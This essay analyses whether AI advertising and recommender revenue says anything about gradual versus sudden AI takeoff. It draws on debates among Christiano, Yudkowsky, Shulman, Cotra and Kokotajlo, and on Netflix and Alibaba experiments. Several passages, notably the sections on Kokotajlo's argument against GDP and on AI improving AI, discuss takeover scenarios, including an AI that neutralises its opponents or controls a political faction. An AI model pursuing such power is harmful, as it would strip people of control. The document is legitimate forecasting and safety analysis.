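Meta's spending plans are better evidence than its remarks because they cost money. Meta spent $19.2 billion on capital investment in 2021 and planned to spend $29–34 billion in 2022, and said this range reflected a significant increase in AI and machine learning investment. The budget also covered offices and other computing equipment, so we can't attribute the whole increase to AI. But the plan suggests that people who could see Meta's internal experiments expected more AI to pay for itself.

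### The case for doubt

Some people who followed AI closely thought its revenue in this period was low. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had recently drafted a long report forecasting when AI would transform the world. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, Cotra (2021) considered what it would mean if such AI arrived as early as 2025. One implication would be that her forecast had put too much weight on the observation that AI "isn't generating a lot of annual revenue right now" and that its added value seemed to be growing fairly smoothly.

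The argument is that if a model only slightly larger than existing ones could transform the economy, existing models should already be having a considerable economic effect. Cotra saw no such effect, and took this as evidence that transformative AI would need much more computing power. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that low revenue was evidence for this, but thought that the recent successes of deep learning and heavy corporate investment mostly offset it. Another participant noted that productivity has often slowed before a new general-purpose technology made it grow quickly, so low revenue might be weak evidence.

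Cotra wrote this in February 2021, and Alphabet and Meta had together earned $231 billion from advertising in 2020, so Cotra was almost certainly not counting all the revenue of companies that used machine learning. The remark makes more sense if it was about what AI itself had added, or about money that customers paid for AI. Cotra gave no figure or definition, and someone could accept every number in the table above and still agree with the remark.

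In the same discussion, someone quoted an earlier comment by Gwern that seems to contradict Gwern's later answer to Altair. Gwern had written that people had so far applied machine learning to almost nothing, because there were too few programmers to do it. Cotra agreed that few people had put in the work, but inferred that it would not have been hugely profitable, since otherwise companies would have moved programmers to it from other projects.

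Gwern then joined the discussion and said the comment was about interesting projects and research, not making money. Anyone who wanted to use deep learning to manage a dairy herd, for example, would find nobody else working on it. Gwern mostly agreed with Cotra's inference but attributed the low returns to inertia. If almost everything else in an organisation is still manual, automating one step gains little, so nobody automates the first step. Cotra agreed that this explained a lot.

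Advertising was different partly because Google's auction is fully automated. No employee has to decide what to do with a prediction, so a better model affects revenue immediately. On a dairy farm, a better prediction about a cow is worth little until someone changes how they feed or treat her. This difference makes Gwern's two comments easier to reconcile. In 2021, a few companies with automated products and vast amounts of data could have been earning a lot from machine learning while most of the economy had barely started to use it.

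The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar argument some years earlier in *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson compared deep learning to an invention that improves only the very largest pipes. Such an invention would produce impressive demonstrations, but its total benefit would be limited if most of the value of pipes lies in the many small ones. Hanson thought prediction was similar because most firms have small problems and messy data. He quoted a computer science expert's view that most people who think they want advanced AI "really just need linear regression on cleaned-up data".

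Hanson argued that if deep learning were about to transform the economy, it should already be creating huge new revenue streams in many applications. Instead, insiders told Hanson that most attempts to apply it produced less value than older methods would have, partly because firms neglected the duller work of deciding what to predict and cleaning the data. This evidence is mainly secondhand, though Altair had a similar impression of the field in about 2017, when most machine learning jobs seemed to be data cleaning and linear regression.

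Hanson expected a few exceptions and allowed that some might be big, so the advertising figures do not refute him. Google and Meta had some of the largest prediction problems in the world, with billions of examples, many of them tied to a payment. Their revenue shows that a few very large prediction problems can bring in a great deal of money. Hanson's argument was also about methods that need plenty of data for each task. Small firms can now use general language models without collecting any training data, which makes the comparison with large pipes less convincing than it was.

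### Machine learning or deep learning

Some of the disagreement about whether AI was already a huge business comes from people using different definitions. Hanson doubted that advanced methods were worth their cost for most firms, but he did not object to learning from data, and the linear regression he recommends is a simple form of machine learning. Altair asked about deep learning, and Gwern's critic accepted that ordinary machine learning could do many of the jobs on the list. Cotra and the people who replied to her switched between "AI", "ML" and "DL".

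In the LessWrong discussion, someone mentioned that Patrick Collison, of the payments company Stripe, had credited machine learning with $1 billion. Another participant pointed out that this was revenue for the merchants who used Stripe, not Stripe's own profit. A third asked how anyone could know that new deep learning methods were responsible. Stripe might instead have collected enough data for its old techniques to work, and chief executives have an incentive to give AI too much credit.

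The choice of term matters a lot for advertising, where companies used machine learning long before they used deep learning.

| Product | Before deep learning | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Google's search advertisements | Click histories at first, statistical models by 2009, logistic regression in 2013 | In use by 2022 |
| Facebook's advertisements and recommendations | Decision trees with logistic regression for advertisements in 2014 | In use for recommendations by 2019 |
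| Google's search results | Largely rules and formulas that engineers built by hand | RankBrain in 2015, BERT in 2019 |

Several of these dates come from papers that describe systems already in operation, so the companies may have adopted the methods earlier. Google and Facebook had large advertising businesses that ran on simple learned models. Advertising had used AI for well over a decade before 2022 if "AI" includes logistic regression. If the term means deep learning, AI contributed only what neural networks added to models that already worked, and the critic's word "marginal" becomes much more plausible.

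Machine learning came later to search results and played a smaller role there. Google introduced RankBrain after 17 years in operation, and kept using its older algorithms. In the US government's antitrust case against the company, Google engineers described hand-built ranking signals. A signal is a measurement that helps to order the results, such as how well the words on a page match the query. An engineer can design the formula for a hand-built signal and still use data to choose the numbers in it.

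Search advertising therefore combined one part that adopted machine learning early with another that adopted it late. People came to Google for the ordinary results, and for most of the company's history those were ranked largely by rules that engineers wrote. Any estimate of how much of the $149 billion came from machine learning has to account for this, because without good results Google would have had far fewer people to show advertisements to.

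## The case that this record supports gradualism

Gradualists can cite advertising as a case of AI developing as they expect. Machine learning made money there while it was still crude, engineers improved it in small steps, and companies spent more on it as it improved. Whether this is evidence about general AI depends on why progress in advertising was gradual and whether the same causes would still operate later. Paul Christiano suggested several such causes in "Takeoff Speeds" and in later conversations.

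### Why valuable AI should come early

One popular argument for a sudden takeoff compares humans with chimpanzees. Our brains are similar, but only humans have gone to the Moon, so a modest change in design can apparently make an enormous difference in ability. Christiano answers that chimpanzees are useless at technology because evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction instead. Evolution can improve those smoothly while other traits change abruptly as side effects. AI developers do select for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to improve fairly smoothly, with people paying for it at each level.

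*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits this argument into two claims: that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for culture all along, and that developers, unlike evolution, will keep pursuing whatever makes their systems more capable. One reader commented that the second claim is stronger than it needs to be, because developers as clumsy as evolution could still produce continuous progress if they judged their systems by usefulness.

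"Takeoff Speeds" also makes an economic argument for gradualism. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier, half that sum would probably have paid for an AI that could radically transform the world. Its owner would have made enormous profits in those six months, so somebody should have built this weaker system first. The argument fails if half the money buys something nearly worthless, or if investors do not see the opportunity.

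A simple idea that everyone had overlooked could still cause a jump. Christiano said in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that this rarely happens in a field where many people have worked, and he expected investment in machine learning to reach tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought an idea worth as much as a tenfold increase in computer size was more likely in machine learning than in aircraft design, but still rare.

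A jump could also come from spending, if researchers had built only small systems and someone suddenly built a huge one. Christiano attributed more than half of the noticeable recent progress to larger training runs. But some runs already cost $10 million or more, and each tenfold increase left less room for a jump from spending alone.

Christiano uses Go as his example of a field without heavy investment. Individual programmers and small teams wrote the best Go programs until DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, put far more money and engineering into the problem. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's best system was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. He thought that fields with more people, such as translation, image recognition and self-driving cars, had instead progressed slowly through sustained work.

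### How advertising fits

Advertising is a crowded field, with dozens of engineers working on a single Google click model for gains of a fraction of a percent. Christiano told AXRP that he would become more sympathetic to a sudden takeoff if progress came in occasional big wins, perhaps from small groups, rather than small, predictable steps. By that test, the work on Google's click model clearly supports gradualism.

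The gains also seem to have shrunk as the field matured. In 2013, Google's engineers reported an 11.2% cut in ranking error from giving each weight its own step size. The largest gain in the 2022 paper was a 0.81% increase in AUC. If the AUC were 0.8, the error would be 0.2, and that increase would cut it by about 3%, less than a third of the earlier gain. The comparison is rough because the data and the methods of calculating AUC differed, but smaller gains are what one would expect if engineers find the large improvements first.

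The 11.2% gain is also slightly awkward for gradualists, because a simple and fairly large improvement may have gone unused for years even though Google's auctions were already bringing in about $6 billion in 2005. Still, it improved an existing product, and no single step turned a worthless click model into a valuable one.

Google's ad auctions made money at every stage of click prediction, from simple click histories to neural networks, even though the predictions were imperfect. A slightly better prediction sometimes put a better advertisement on the page, so the company had a reason to fund each small improvement.

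Google's advertising revenue grew from about $6 billion in 2005 to $209.5 billion in 2021, roughly 25% a year. At that rate, going from $6 billion to $100 billion takes between twelve and thirteen years. Christiano told Eliezer Yudkowsky in September 2021 that if an AI could end the world out of nowhere, we should also see products worth $100 billion a year appear out of nowhere. Google's advertising business, one of the few products of that size, took years to reach it.

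Investment rose too, but Google's chip budget in about 2014 and Meta's capital spending plan for 2022 cover different things, so comparing them does not give a growth rate. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a transcript of an online discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman noted that Nvidia's share price had risen more than fiftyfold since 2014. He expected the use of AI chips to keep growing at an enormous rate and the buyers to make money from them.

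Translation supports gradualism less clearly. Christiano called it a slog, but Google Translate improved suddenly when it switched to a neural network. His view allows for this, because he expected usefulness to rise smoothly overall, with the size of each visible step depending on somewhat arbitrary decisions about when to release a new version. The jump came partly from such a decision, since Google held the better system back until it was cheap enough to run.

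### What Christiano and Shulman expected

In the September 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky doubted that AI could earn huge profits before it became dangerous, because he expected regulation to block most of its uses. Christiano thought that AI could fairly easily reach a few hundred billion dollars of revenue a year if companies redirected their existing technology research towards it. He estimated that research and development spending was then about $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware, and guessed that the eventual total would be in the trillions.

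Christiano was probably not counting advertising as AI revenue, since he described a few hundred billion dollars as an amount AI could reach. Google, Meta and Amazon earned about $356 billion from advertising in 2021, so AI had already reached that amount if advertising is counted.

Christiano mentioned Google's size after Yudkowsky remarked that his view seemed to require very wide adoption of AI. Christiano replied that adoption need not involve many people or firms. He said Google was already about 1% of the US economy, and that in his scenario Google and its peers would be more like 10–20%. The 1% was an offhand figure for the whole company, and he used it to describe how concentrated a future AI industry might be.

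Advertising alone could hardly produce the future Christiano forecasts. If a company's revenue grows by 25% a year and the economy by 4%, the company's share of the economy grows tenfold in a little over twelve years. But businesses buy advertising to sell other things, and they are very unlikely to spend a tenth of national output on it. For the forecast to come true, AI has to succeed in many other markets, and the growth of advertising is only a limited guide to whether it will.

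Christiano expected success to carry over because he thought the different uses of machine learning were "all the same stuff". He thought a technique that helped with general problem-solving would also help with what people were already doing with machine learning. If so, companies paying for better predictions would also have a reason to pay for early steps towards general AI. A gradualist who cites advertising needs something like this premise, but Christiano gave little argument for it in the conversation.

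Google's choices give gradualism mixed support. The company left attention layers, the main component of modern language models, out of its click model because a simpler method was better value. But it used them, through BERT, to improve its search results.

Shulman expected a lot of economic value to "leak out" before AI reached human level, because systems with weaker general intelligence could compensate with other advantages, such as huge amounts of experience. Click models, which he did not mention, are an extreme case. They learn from far more examples than any person could study, but can only predict clicks.

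In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman identifies parts of the US economy where regulation would not stop AI from being useful. Manufacturing is worth trillions of dollars, and the law already permits robotic factories. Warehouses and software development face few restrictions. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could pass on a machine's advice and serve more people. Shulman expected the economic effect to accelerate, partly because later systems could manage their own deployment.

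Shulman came closer than Christiano to citing existing products. Yudkowsky had suggested that AI chips might mostly serve the fringes of the economy, such as virtual companions. Shulman answered that the applications at big technology companies were much larger and "actual current use". These companies could quickly put AI into their own software, web services and internal processes without needing a regulator's permission. He was still talking mainly about the future market, and suggested that something like ten times the largest technology firms was a better picture of it.

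Most of the gradualists' numerical forecasts were also about growth that had not happened yet. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, would quickly reach a starting revenue below $10 million a year and then double annually. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* discusses the compute-centric framework, in which Tom Davidson predicted that going from partial to full automation of human work would take about three years. Neither treats advertising as a prediction that had already come true. Advertising would have been a weak example, since Google's and Facebook's advertising businesses were already very large when Christiano published "Takeoff Speeds" in 2018.

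### From click models to general AI

The record supports the claim that machine learning can improve continuously and make money early when companies invest heavily in it. It is less clear how often this happens. Advertising rewards partial success, because a model that is right slightly more often earns slightly more, and a badly chosen advertisement usually does little harm. This is probably one reason advertising was among the first uses of machine learning to earn large sums. The most profitable early uses were therefore mostly tasks where imperfect systems make money, and anyone who generalizes from them may overestimate how often such systems make money elsewhere.

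The record doesn't show whether the last steps before general AI will be gradual. Most stories of a sudden takeoff involve AI that improves AI, and click models do not design better click models. Christiano has a separate argument about that stage, which supposes that human researchers can double the productivity of AI systems every year. Once AI does as much of the research as humans do, the total effort has doubled, so the next doubling takes about six months, and the one after that might take three. Progress becomes very fast, but it starts from the pace that humans had already set. On this view, the world would also have had useful AI for at least a year or two beforehand.

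A critic could accept everything in the advertising record and still think that AI will contribute almost nothing to research until it crosses some threshold, and then contribute a great deal. The record can't be used to test that argument, because click models did none of the research.

Early economic value is compatible with an abrupt ending, as Shulman's forecast illustrates. He expected AI to produce a lot of economic value before an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and he expected broadly human-level AI to lead to that explosion in less than a year. Advertising revenue fits the first part of this forecast but doesn't help us judge the second.

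Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested in the same series of discussions that Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on basically everything up to the point where Yudkowsky expected a sudden change. If that is right, both should have expected profitable click models in 2021, so the existence of such models is little reason to prefer either view.

Christiano did name one earlier difference, which was that low overall growth in AI would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because Christiano expected AI to grow to absurd levels quite fast, while Yudkowsky's view was compatible with it staying small. Fast growth must then count at least a little in Christiano's favour. Growth of 25% a year for sixteen years is impressive for a large business but not absurd, and part of it came from users and advertisers moving online.

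## The case that narrow AI revenue says little about general AI

Yudkowsky's view is compatible with AI having earned a lot before 2022. He expects that after any sudden takeoff, people will be able to find earlier systems that pointed towards it, some of them profitable. But he thinks those systems need not have had nearly as large an effect, so their revenue is weak evidence of how suddenly the decisive one will arrive. He argued this in September 2021, in written comments on "Takeoff Speeds" and in the conversation with Christiano that followed.

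### Most of the technology without most of the effect

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky agrees that the slightly worse AI will probably come first, but rejects the claim that its effect would be almost as large. He argues that a system with 19 of the 20 ideas a later one needs wouldn't necessarily have 95% of the later system's ability, and that 95% of the ability wouldn't necessarily produce 95% of the effect.

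One of Yudkowsky's examples is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in a Chicago squash court. The pile was almost the same an hour before it sustained a chain reaction. Whether a reaction grows or dies out depends on how many new fissions each fission causes on average. After 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.999 shrinks the reaction to about 1/22,000 of its starting size, while an average of 1.001 makes it grow about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky expects AI that improves AI to have a similar threshold.

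Yudkowsky's other main example is chimpanzees, which have perhaps 95% of the machinery of the human brain but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for technology. Yudkowsky replies that evolution can only change a limited number of genes at a time, yet humans became able to do many new things at once. He concludes that there must be some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design that produces very broad ability, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI developers might come across something similar.

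A week later, in a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said the difference between chimpanzees and humans was mostly brain size, plus more of the changes already under way in other primates. Yudkowsky said his view did not require a major new algorithm between the two species. He was more confident that primates had acquired better algorithms than dinosaurs had. This weakens the example as evidence for a single missing idea, but it is still a case where effects grew far faster than the design changed.

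Yudkowsky also had trouble thinking of any clear case in which a precursor with 95% of the technology had even 10% of the effect. Click prediction seems to be such a case, since a model slightly less accurate than the best probably brings in most of the revenue that the best model would.

He accepts that some competitive industries improve through many small innovations, and that industries sometimes make money on the way to a decisive technology. For example, he imagines a superhuman translation program that sells well for six months before the world ends. Advertising revenue rises smoothly with accuracy because it is the sum of results from billions of separate searches. A better result on one search does not improve the next, whereas each round of fission in a reactor causes the next. Advertising is a good counterexample to the idea that precursors rarely make money, but it provides little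 evidence about AI that uses its improvements to improve itself further.

Christiano claimed that earlier systems could do practically the same thing as the decisive one, only more slowly. He said he had no strong view about precursors that contain 90% of the technology. In the follow-up, he imagined a graph of how long each AI would need to become vastly more capable by improving itself without human help. He suggested, as a natural guess, that this time would halve every year. At that rate, an AI that needed two years would come about thirteen years before one that needed two hours, because two years is about 17,500 hours, or thirteen doublings of two hours.

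Cotra suggested that the real disagreement was about where the graph begins. Existing systems would never get there alone, so their time is infinite. Christiano expected the first finite time to be large, while Yudkowsky expected it to be fairly small. A click model's time is infinite however accurate the model is, so sixteen years of progress in click prediction would add no points to the graph.

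### Revenue off the path

Yudkowsky also said that gradualism rules out a surprise only if people have already invested heavily in the particular technology that becomes dangerous when scaled up. If they invested in a related technology instead, one group could still spend a billion dollars on the crucial approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Christiano suggested that the relevant technology should at least include using AI to automate AI research. Yudkowsky questioned whether it should be included unless that was "the path that leads to destroying the world."

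He thinks new technologies often start in a small part of a large field. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny share of all spending on machines for travel, and the first reactor for a tiny share of military research. Companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of similar size and resources was building a Go program like it. If general AI arrives this way, the $356 billion that Google, Meta and Amazon earned from advertising in 2021 is no better a guide to when it will arrive than railway revenue in 1903 was to when someone would fly.

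Christiano thought these examples supported his view. He argued that for general AI to arrive as AlphaGo did, in a field with little investment, people would have to neglect a technology that could give them a decisive advantage over everyone else. He also said that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it was important, and that aviation became an industry along the way.

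Christiano considered the atomic bomb about the most extreme case he could find plausible, but the Manhattan Project still took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman says a large search for sudden jumps in technology found nuclear weapons to be extremely unusual. He also says the big gains in military power per dollar came with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade.

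These replies make a neglected path less likely only if investors can recognise the right path. Yudkowsky doubted that they could. He thought gradualism assumed a world without "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's term for things that can be found out but are not yet widely known. Still, he did not rule out that general AI lies further along a path that has already made earlier investors rich. His argument shows that revenue off the path to general AI is irrelevant. It applies to advertising only if click models were off that path, which depends on how they relate to later systems.

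### Where data are plentiful

Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky would be surprised if, ten years later, AI were a pretty big deal economically but general AI still didn't exist. Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised, and would assume that people had built useful things with gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, in areas with "massively collectible datasets" or where a system could learn by playing against itself.

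Yudkowsky thinks gradient descent learns shallow patterns far faster than evolution can, and that the result resembles intelligence wherever there is enough data but does not generalise much beyond that data. He did not mention advertising here, but Google's click model, which learned a single skill from a hundred billion examples, closely fits his description.

If advertising succeeded early because clicks supply plenty of labelled data, its revenue mostly shows where such data are easy to collect. Nobody has records of a hundred billion research projects marked as successes or failures, so progress in click prediction would be a poor guide to when AI could do research.

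Text is also a massively collectible dataset, which is a problem for this argument. Yudkowsky described GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". If shallow patterns in enough text can produce real generality, then plentiful data does not distinguish harmless narrow systems from the ones that matter. Yudkowsky was aware of this possibility, and said only that nobody had yet seen anything that generalised more widely than gradient descent but less widely than humans.

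Yudkowsky also listed what he thought the world might see within those ten years, including self-driving cars, a much better version of Codex, and an AI companion industry worth a hundred billion dollars. His view was therefore compatible with narrow AI earning sums similar to the advertising revenue of 2021.

### Whether narrow AI could fulfil the gradualist prediction

Christiano predicted that, well before any explosion, AI would make humans and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. Yudkowsky asked whether an old, narrow algorithm could fulfil this prediction if it helped lay out Google's AI chips, and researchers with those chips then wrote a paper in one month instead of two. He assumed Christiano would say no, but wanted to know why it wouldn't count.

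Christiano said narrow AI would count if it made the entire field move twice as fast. Yudkowsky asked whether that included the journal editors who approve the papers. Christiano said he meant the field's overall output, with whatever bottlenecks it has.

This standard is hard to meet. If chip layout takes 10% of the time needed for progress, an algorithm that does it instantly makes the field only 11% faster (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). To double the speed, AI has to eliminate work that takes half the time, or speed up nearly everything. Christiano accepted that his prediction would be wrong if human gatekeepers always remained the bottleneck. He also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI for research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing.

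Advertising models do not meet this standard, since they did none of the research. Their revenue helped pay for it, but revenue from selling phones could have done the same. If paying for research were enough, almost any profitable product could fulfil the prediction, and the prediction would no longer be about AI.

In the follow-up, Cotra offered the more relevant example of Google, which was already using machine learning to decide how to share work among its AI chips. Yudkowsky replied that this use had an obvious saturation point, whereas a much better Codex could be useful in many more parts of the economy. Cotra agreed that Codex mattered more and said she had only meant to show that companies were free to use AI in this way.

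Click prediction also has a saturation point, so its revenue can be very large and still approach a ceiling. In the auction between advertisers A and B, once the model predicts both click rates correctly, more accuracy doesn't improve the choice of advertisement.

### Chips and the fringes of the economy

Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction when Shulman predicted enormous growth in the use of AI chips. He found the prediction fairly plausible, partly because the growth could come from profitable uses, such as virtual companions, that "hover around on the economic fringes instead of feeding into core production cycles". He could easily imagine a world that used huge numbers of AI chips but still had a disappointing economy. He had told Christiano that the market values of Bitcoin and Tesla had soared without much effect on steel production.

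Shulman called Yudkowsky's example of imagined anime companions misleading because it understated the potential market more than tenfold. He pointed to the much larger uses at big technology companies. Hollywood and video games were much bigger than anime, and software and the logistics of Amazon and Walmart were bigger still.

Yudkowsky replied that size mattered less than what the uses led to. He argued that better AI in video games would not speed up core production. He found Amazon's logistics more interesting, but said Amazon could not ship ten times as much just because its warehouse costs fell tenfold. Shulman answered that Amazon's sales had grown faster than its logistics costs had fallen, and that it still had a lot of market share to win.

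Shulman was right about the size of current uses. In 2021, three companies earned more than three times as much from advertising alone as Yudkowsky had imagined a future companion industry would earn. But advertising is still on the fringes in Yudkowsky's sense. Google may help a shop sell more yarn by choosing a better advertisement, but that doesn't make the next chip factory cheaper to build.

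In the follow-up discussion, he imagined AI speeding up every stage of chipmaking, with no other bottleneck, so that chip production quadrupled from 2.5% of world output. Total output would rise by less than 10%, but he said this would look much more like part of an intelligence explosion. He would therefore give more weight to modest growth in the right industry than to a much larger advertising business.

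He also distrusted revenue because income can differ greatly from the value a technology creates. If several companies sell similar programming tools, competition may keep their earnings low however much the tools improve. Income can also be high partly for reasons other than the technology. Google's click models would have earned much less at a search engine that few people used.

### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

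Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) criticises the use of world output in particular. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and thinks it could easily come before growth accelerates.

Economic growth is a reliable sign of danger from AI only if the abilities that speed up the economy are similar to those that cause a point of no return, and the delays before each effect are also similar. To speed up the world economy, AI may have to be cheaper than the many workers it replaces, and companies have to design products and build factories. But a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to control a political faction. Governments in a kind of cold war might also keep their best AI off the market.

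Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output only began to grow much faster around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy, which may show only that conquest can come before growth.

He also describes two futures in which Christiano's test gives the wrong answer. In one, very profitable AI and several minor disasters alarm everyone years in advance, but new technology spreads slowly. Growth then jumps from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%, which counts as a fast takeoff under the test even though people had plenty of warning. In the other, a government suddenly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It soon neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. This counts as a slow takeoff because output doubles over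 four years before it doubles in one.

One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra growth should come before any catastrophe. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require AI to automate something like 30% of human tasks, and by then it may also be able to do the tasks needed for a takeover. This is plausible for general systems but applies much less to click models, which could have kept improving for decades without gaining any political or military skill.

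Kokotajlo agrees that the market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better measure than GDP. That measure would have been hard to use in 2021, because much of the leading AI research took place inside companies like Alphabet, whose value depended heavily on advertising. His argument also weakens one case for doubting gradualism, because if AI can advance a long way before GDP responds, the lack of a visible effect on growth in 2021 was not much evidence that AI was weak.

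### Whether the view can earn credit

Yudkowsky wrote that people who found "Takeoff Speeds" convincing were the sort who had been surprised by AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted crazy events at the end and none beforehand, so he could not tell what it ruled out. He accepted that they might disagree about something with no observable consequences until the end, but said that in that case Yudkowsky should not claim that his own worldview had made great predictions or that Christiano's had made bad ones.

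Christiano is right that a view which allows AI to earn either a lot or a little before takeoff gets no credit for either outcome. But Yudkowsky may still be right that revenue is no guide to takeoff, just as a seismologist who can't predict earthquakes may be right that rainfall is no guide to them.

The seismologist cannot then cite a dry year as support for their own theory, and Yudkowsky likewise cannot cite low AI revenue as support for his. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* describes people who would give gradualism no credit for ChatGPT because they had always expected governments to keep AI out of areas like housing and medicine. The post suggests looking for measures other than GDP and considering which of them would have shown computers replacing typists. If neither successful products nor GDP can count in favour of gradualism, very little evidence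 could support it before the outcome is known.

Yudkowsky's view can be partly tested, however. A commenter on *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* separates two of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a sudden takeoff. One is specific to general intelligence and implies nothing about advertising. The other is that sudden jumps are common in the history of technology, which implies that they should also be fairly common in ordinary AI. The steady progress of click prediction is weak evidence against this second reason.

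Yudkowsky said that he could not have known in 2015 that Go would break its trend, so he would have had to bet on a group of trends. Christiano and Cotra were happy to bet on how many trends in a group would break upwards, but they did not settle on terms. Yudkowsky did make one general prediction, that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a task to surpassing the best humans at it. Shulman proposed another sign, a sudden large improvement in programming or competition mathematics that came from a new discovery rather than more computing power. Yudkowsky agreed that this was much more likely on his view than on Christiano's.

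He also judged new results as they came out. In a later exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky, he called one result from October 2021 "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. In November he wrote that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little play, would falsify Christiano's view of current AI if the reports were true.

The two eventually found a clear disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI could win a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Christiano initially gave about 4%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by about four to one on those numbers. This is less clearly evidence against gradualism about valuable technology, because Christiano expected jumps to be most common where people had invested little, and few people in 2021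 were paying for AI that could solve olympiad problems.

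## How much revenue depended on the learning

Google, Meta and Amazon would have earned some of their $356 billion in advertising revenue in 2021 without any machine learning. How much they would have lost depends on what they would have used instead. They could have shown items in random order, ranked them by popularity or by hand-written rules, used a simple learned model such as logistic regression, or kept the previous year's model.

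Companies rarely publish how such a change affects revenue. Most of the public evidence is about viewing, clicks or sales of goods, and some of the best comes from Netflix, whose viewers pay a subscription. Applying this evidence to advertising takes some guesswork.

### Replacing Netflix's recommender

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much engagement, the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, would fall if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one. Random recommendations would reduce it by 16%, and showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce it by 12%. Matrix factorisation, which gives each user and each title a list of numbers, would reduce it by only 4%. Netflix had used that method about ten years earlier.

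These figures come from a simulation. The researchers fitted a statistical model of viewers' choices to 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million American users, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from. The main difficulty was separating the effect of a recommendation from the user's own taste, because a recommender shows people what they already wanted to watch. Netflix varies some recommendations at random, so similar users see different titles, and the researchers used those differences to separate the two.

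They checked the model against a five-week experiment in which Netflix showed some categories of title more often and others less often to eight groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of where viewing would go had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual results.

The 4% could be too high, because the simulated matrix factorisation was a basic, untuned version, and Netflix's real system in 2015 was probably better. It could also be too low, because the simulation assumes that people would trust worse recommendations as much as the current ones. Most of the researchers were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company.

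Simple methods account for most of the 16-percentage-point difference between random recommendations and the 2025 system. Ranking by popularity recovers 4 points, matrix factorisation another 8, and about ten years of later work the last 4. On these numbers, learning each user's taste was worth a lot, but a simple model could provide most of that benefit.

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, measured the effect of updates to Netflix's recommender. For 60 days between February and April 2025, Netflix kept an old version running for one group of subscribers and continued updating the system for another. The experiment covered 8,559,252 people. Those with the updated version watched 0.37% more hours and watched something on 0.21% more days. The updates were routine, such as new training procedures and different weights for users'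 actions.

Gains of 0.21% every two months would compound to about 13% over ten years. Zielnicki and colleagues estimated a gain of only about 4% over a similar period. Progress may have been unusually fast in 2025, or each update may replace part of the gain from earlier ones. Either way, a company that adds up the results of its successful tests could easily overestimate how much its models have improved.

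### Why a share of activity is not an effect

About 80% of viewing on Netflix comes from its recommendations, according to Aridor and colleagues, who take the figure from a 2015 paper by Gomez-Uribe and Hunt. But replacing those recommendations with random ones would reduce engagement by only about 16%, because people can search for what they want or settle for something else.

Zielnicki and colleagues also explain why people so often watch what Netflix recommends. They compared users who received a recommendation for a title with average users who did not. About 51% of the difference in viewing arose because the first group was more likely to watch the title even without the recommendation. Another 42% came from choosing people whom a recommendation was especially likely to sway, and only 7% came from the general effect of putting a title in front of someone.

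An experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, supports the same point with sales data. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (USC Marshall, 2023), by Tianshu Sun and colleagues, describes how Alibaba stopped using personal data in homepage recommendations for half of the 555,800 people in the experiment. The other half kept their usual recommendations, based on their demographics and their past browsing, clicks and purchases. Without personal data, the same algorithm could use only information about products and sellers, so it mostly recommended whatever was popular.

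The number of different products on people's homepages fell from about 4 million to 280,000, and homepage sales fell by 81.1%, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun works. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their homepage sales, compared with 79% for leading sellers.

*How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined how the same customers used search. Average homepage sales per customer fell from 1.363 to 0.257 units of currency, a loss of 1.106. Sales through search rose by 0.584, or 6.4%, which made up for 52.8% of the loss. Search must therefore normally have brought in about 9.1 per customer, and homepage and search together about 10.5. The net loss of 0.52 was about 5% of that total.

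So the experiment gives a loss of 81% for the homepage alone, but 5% for the homepage and search combined. The homepage normally accounted for about 13% of sales through the two channels, so the combined loss could not have been much more than 13% even if nobody had searched more.

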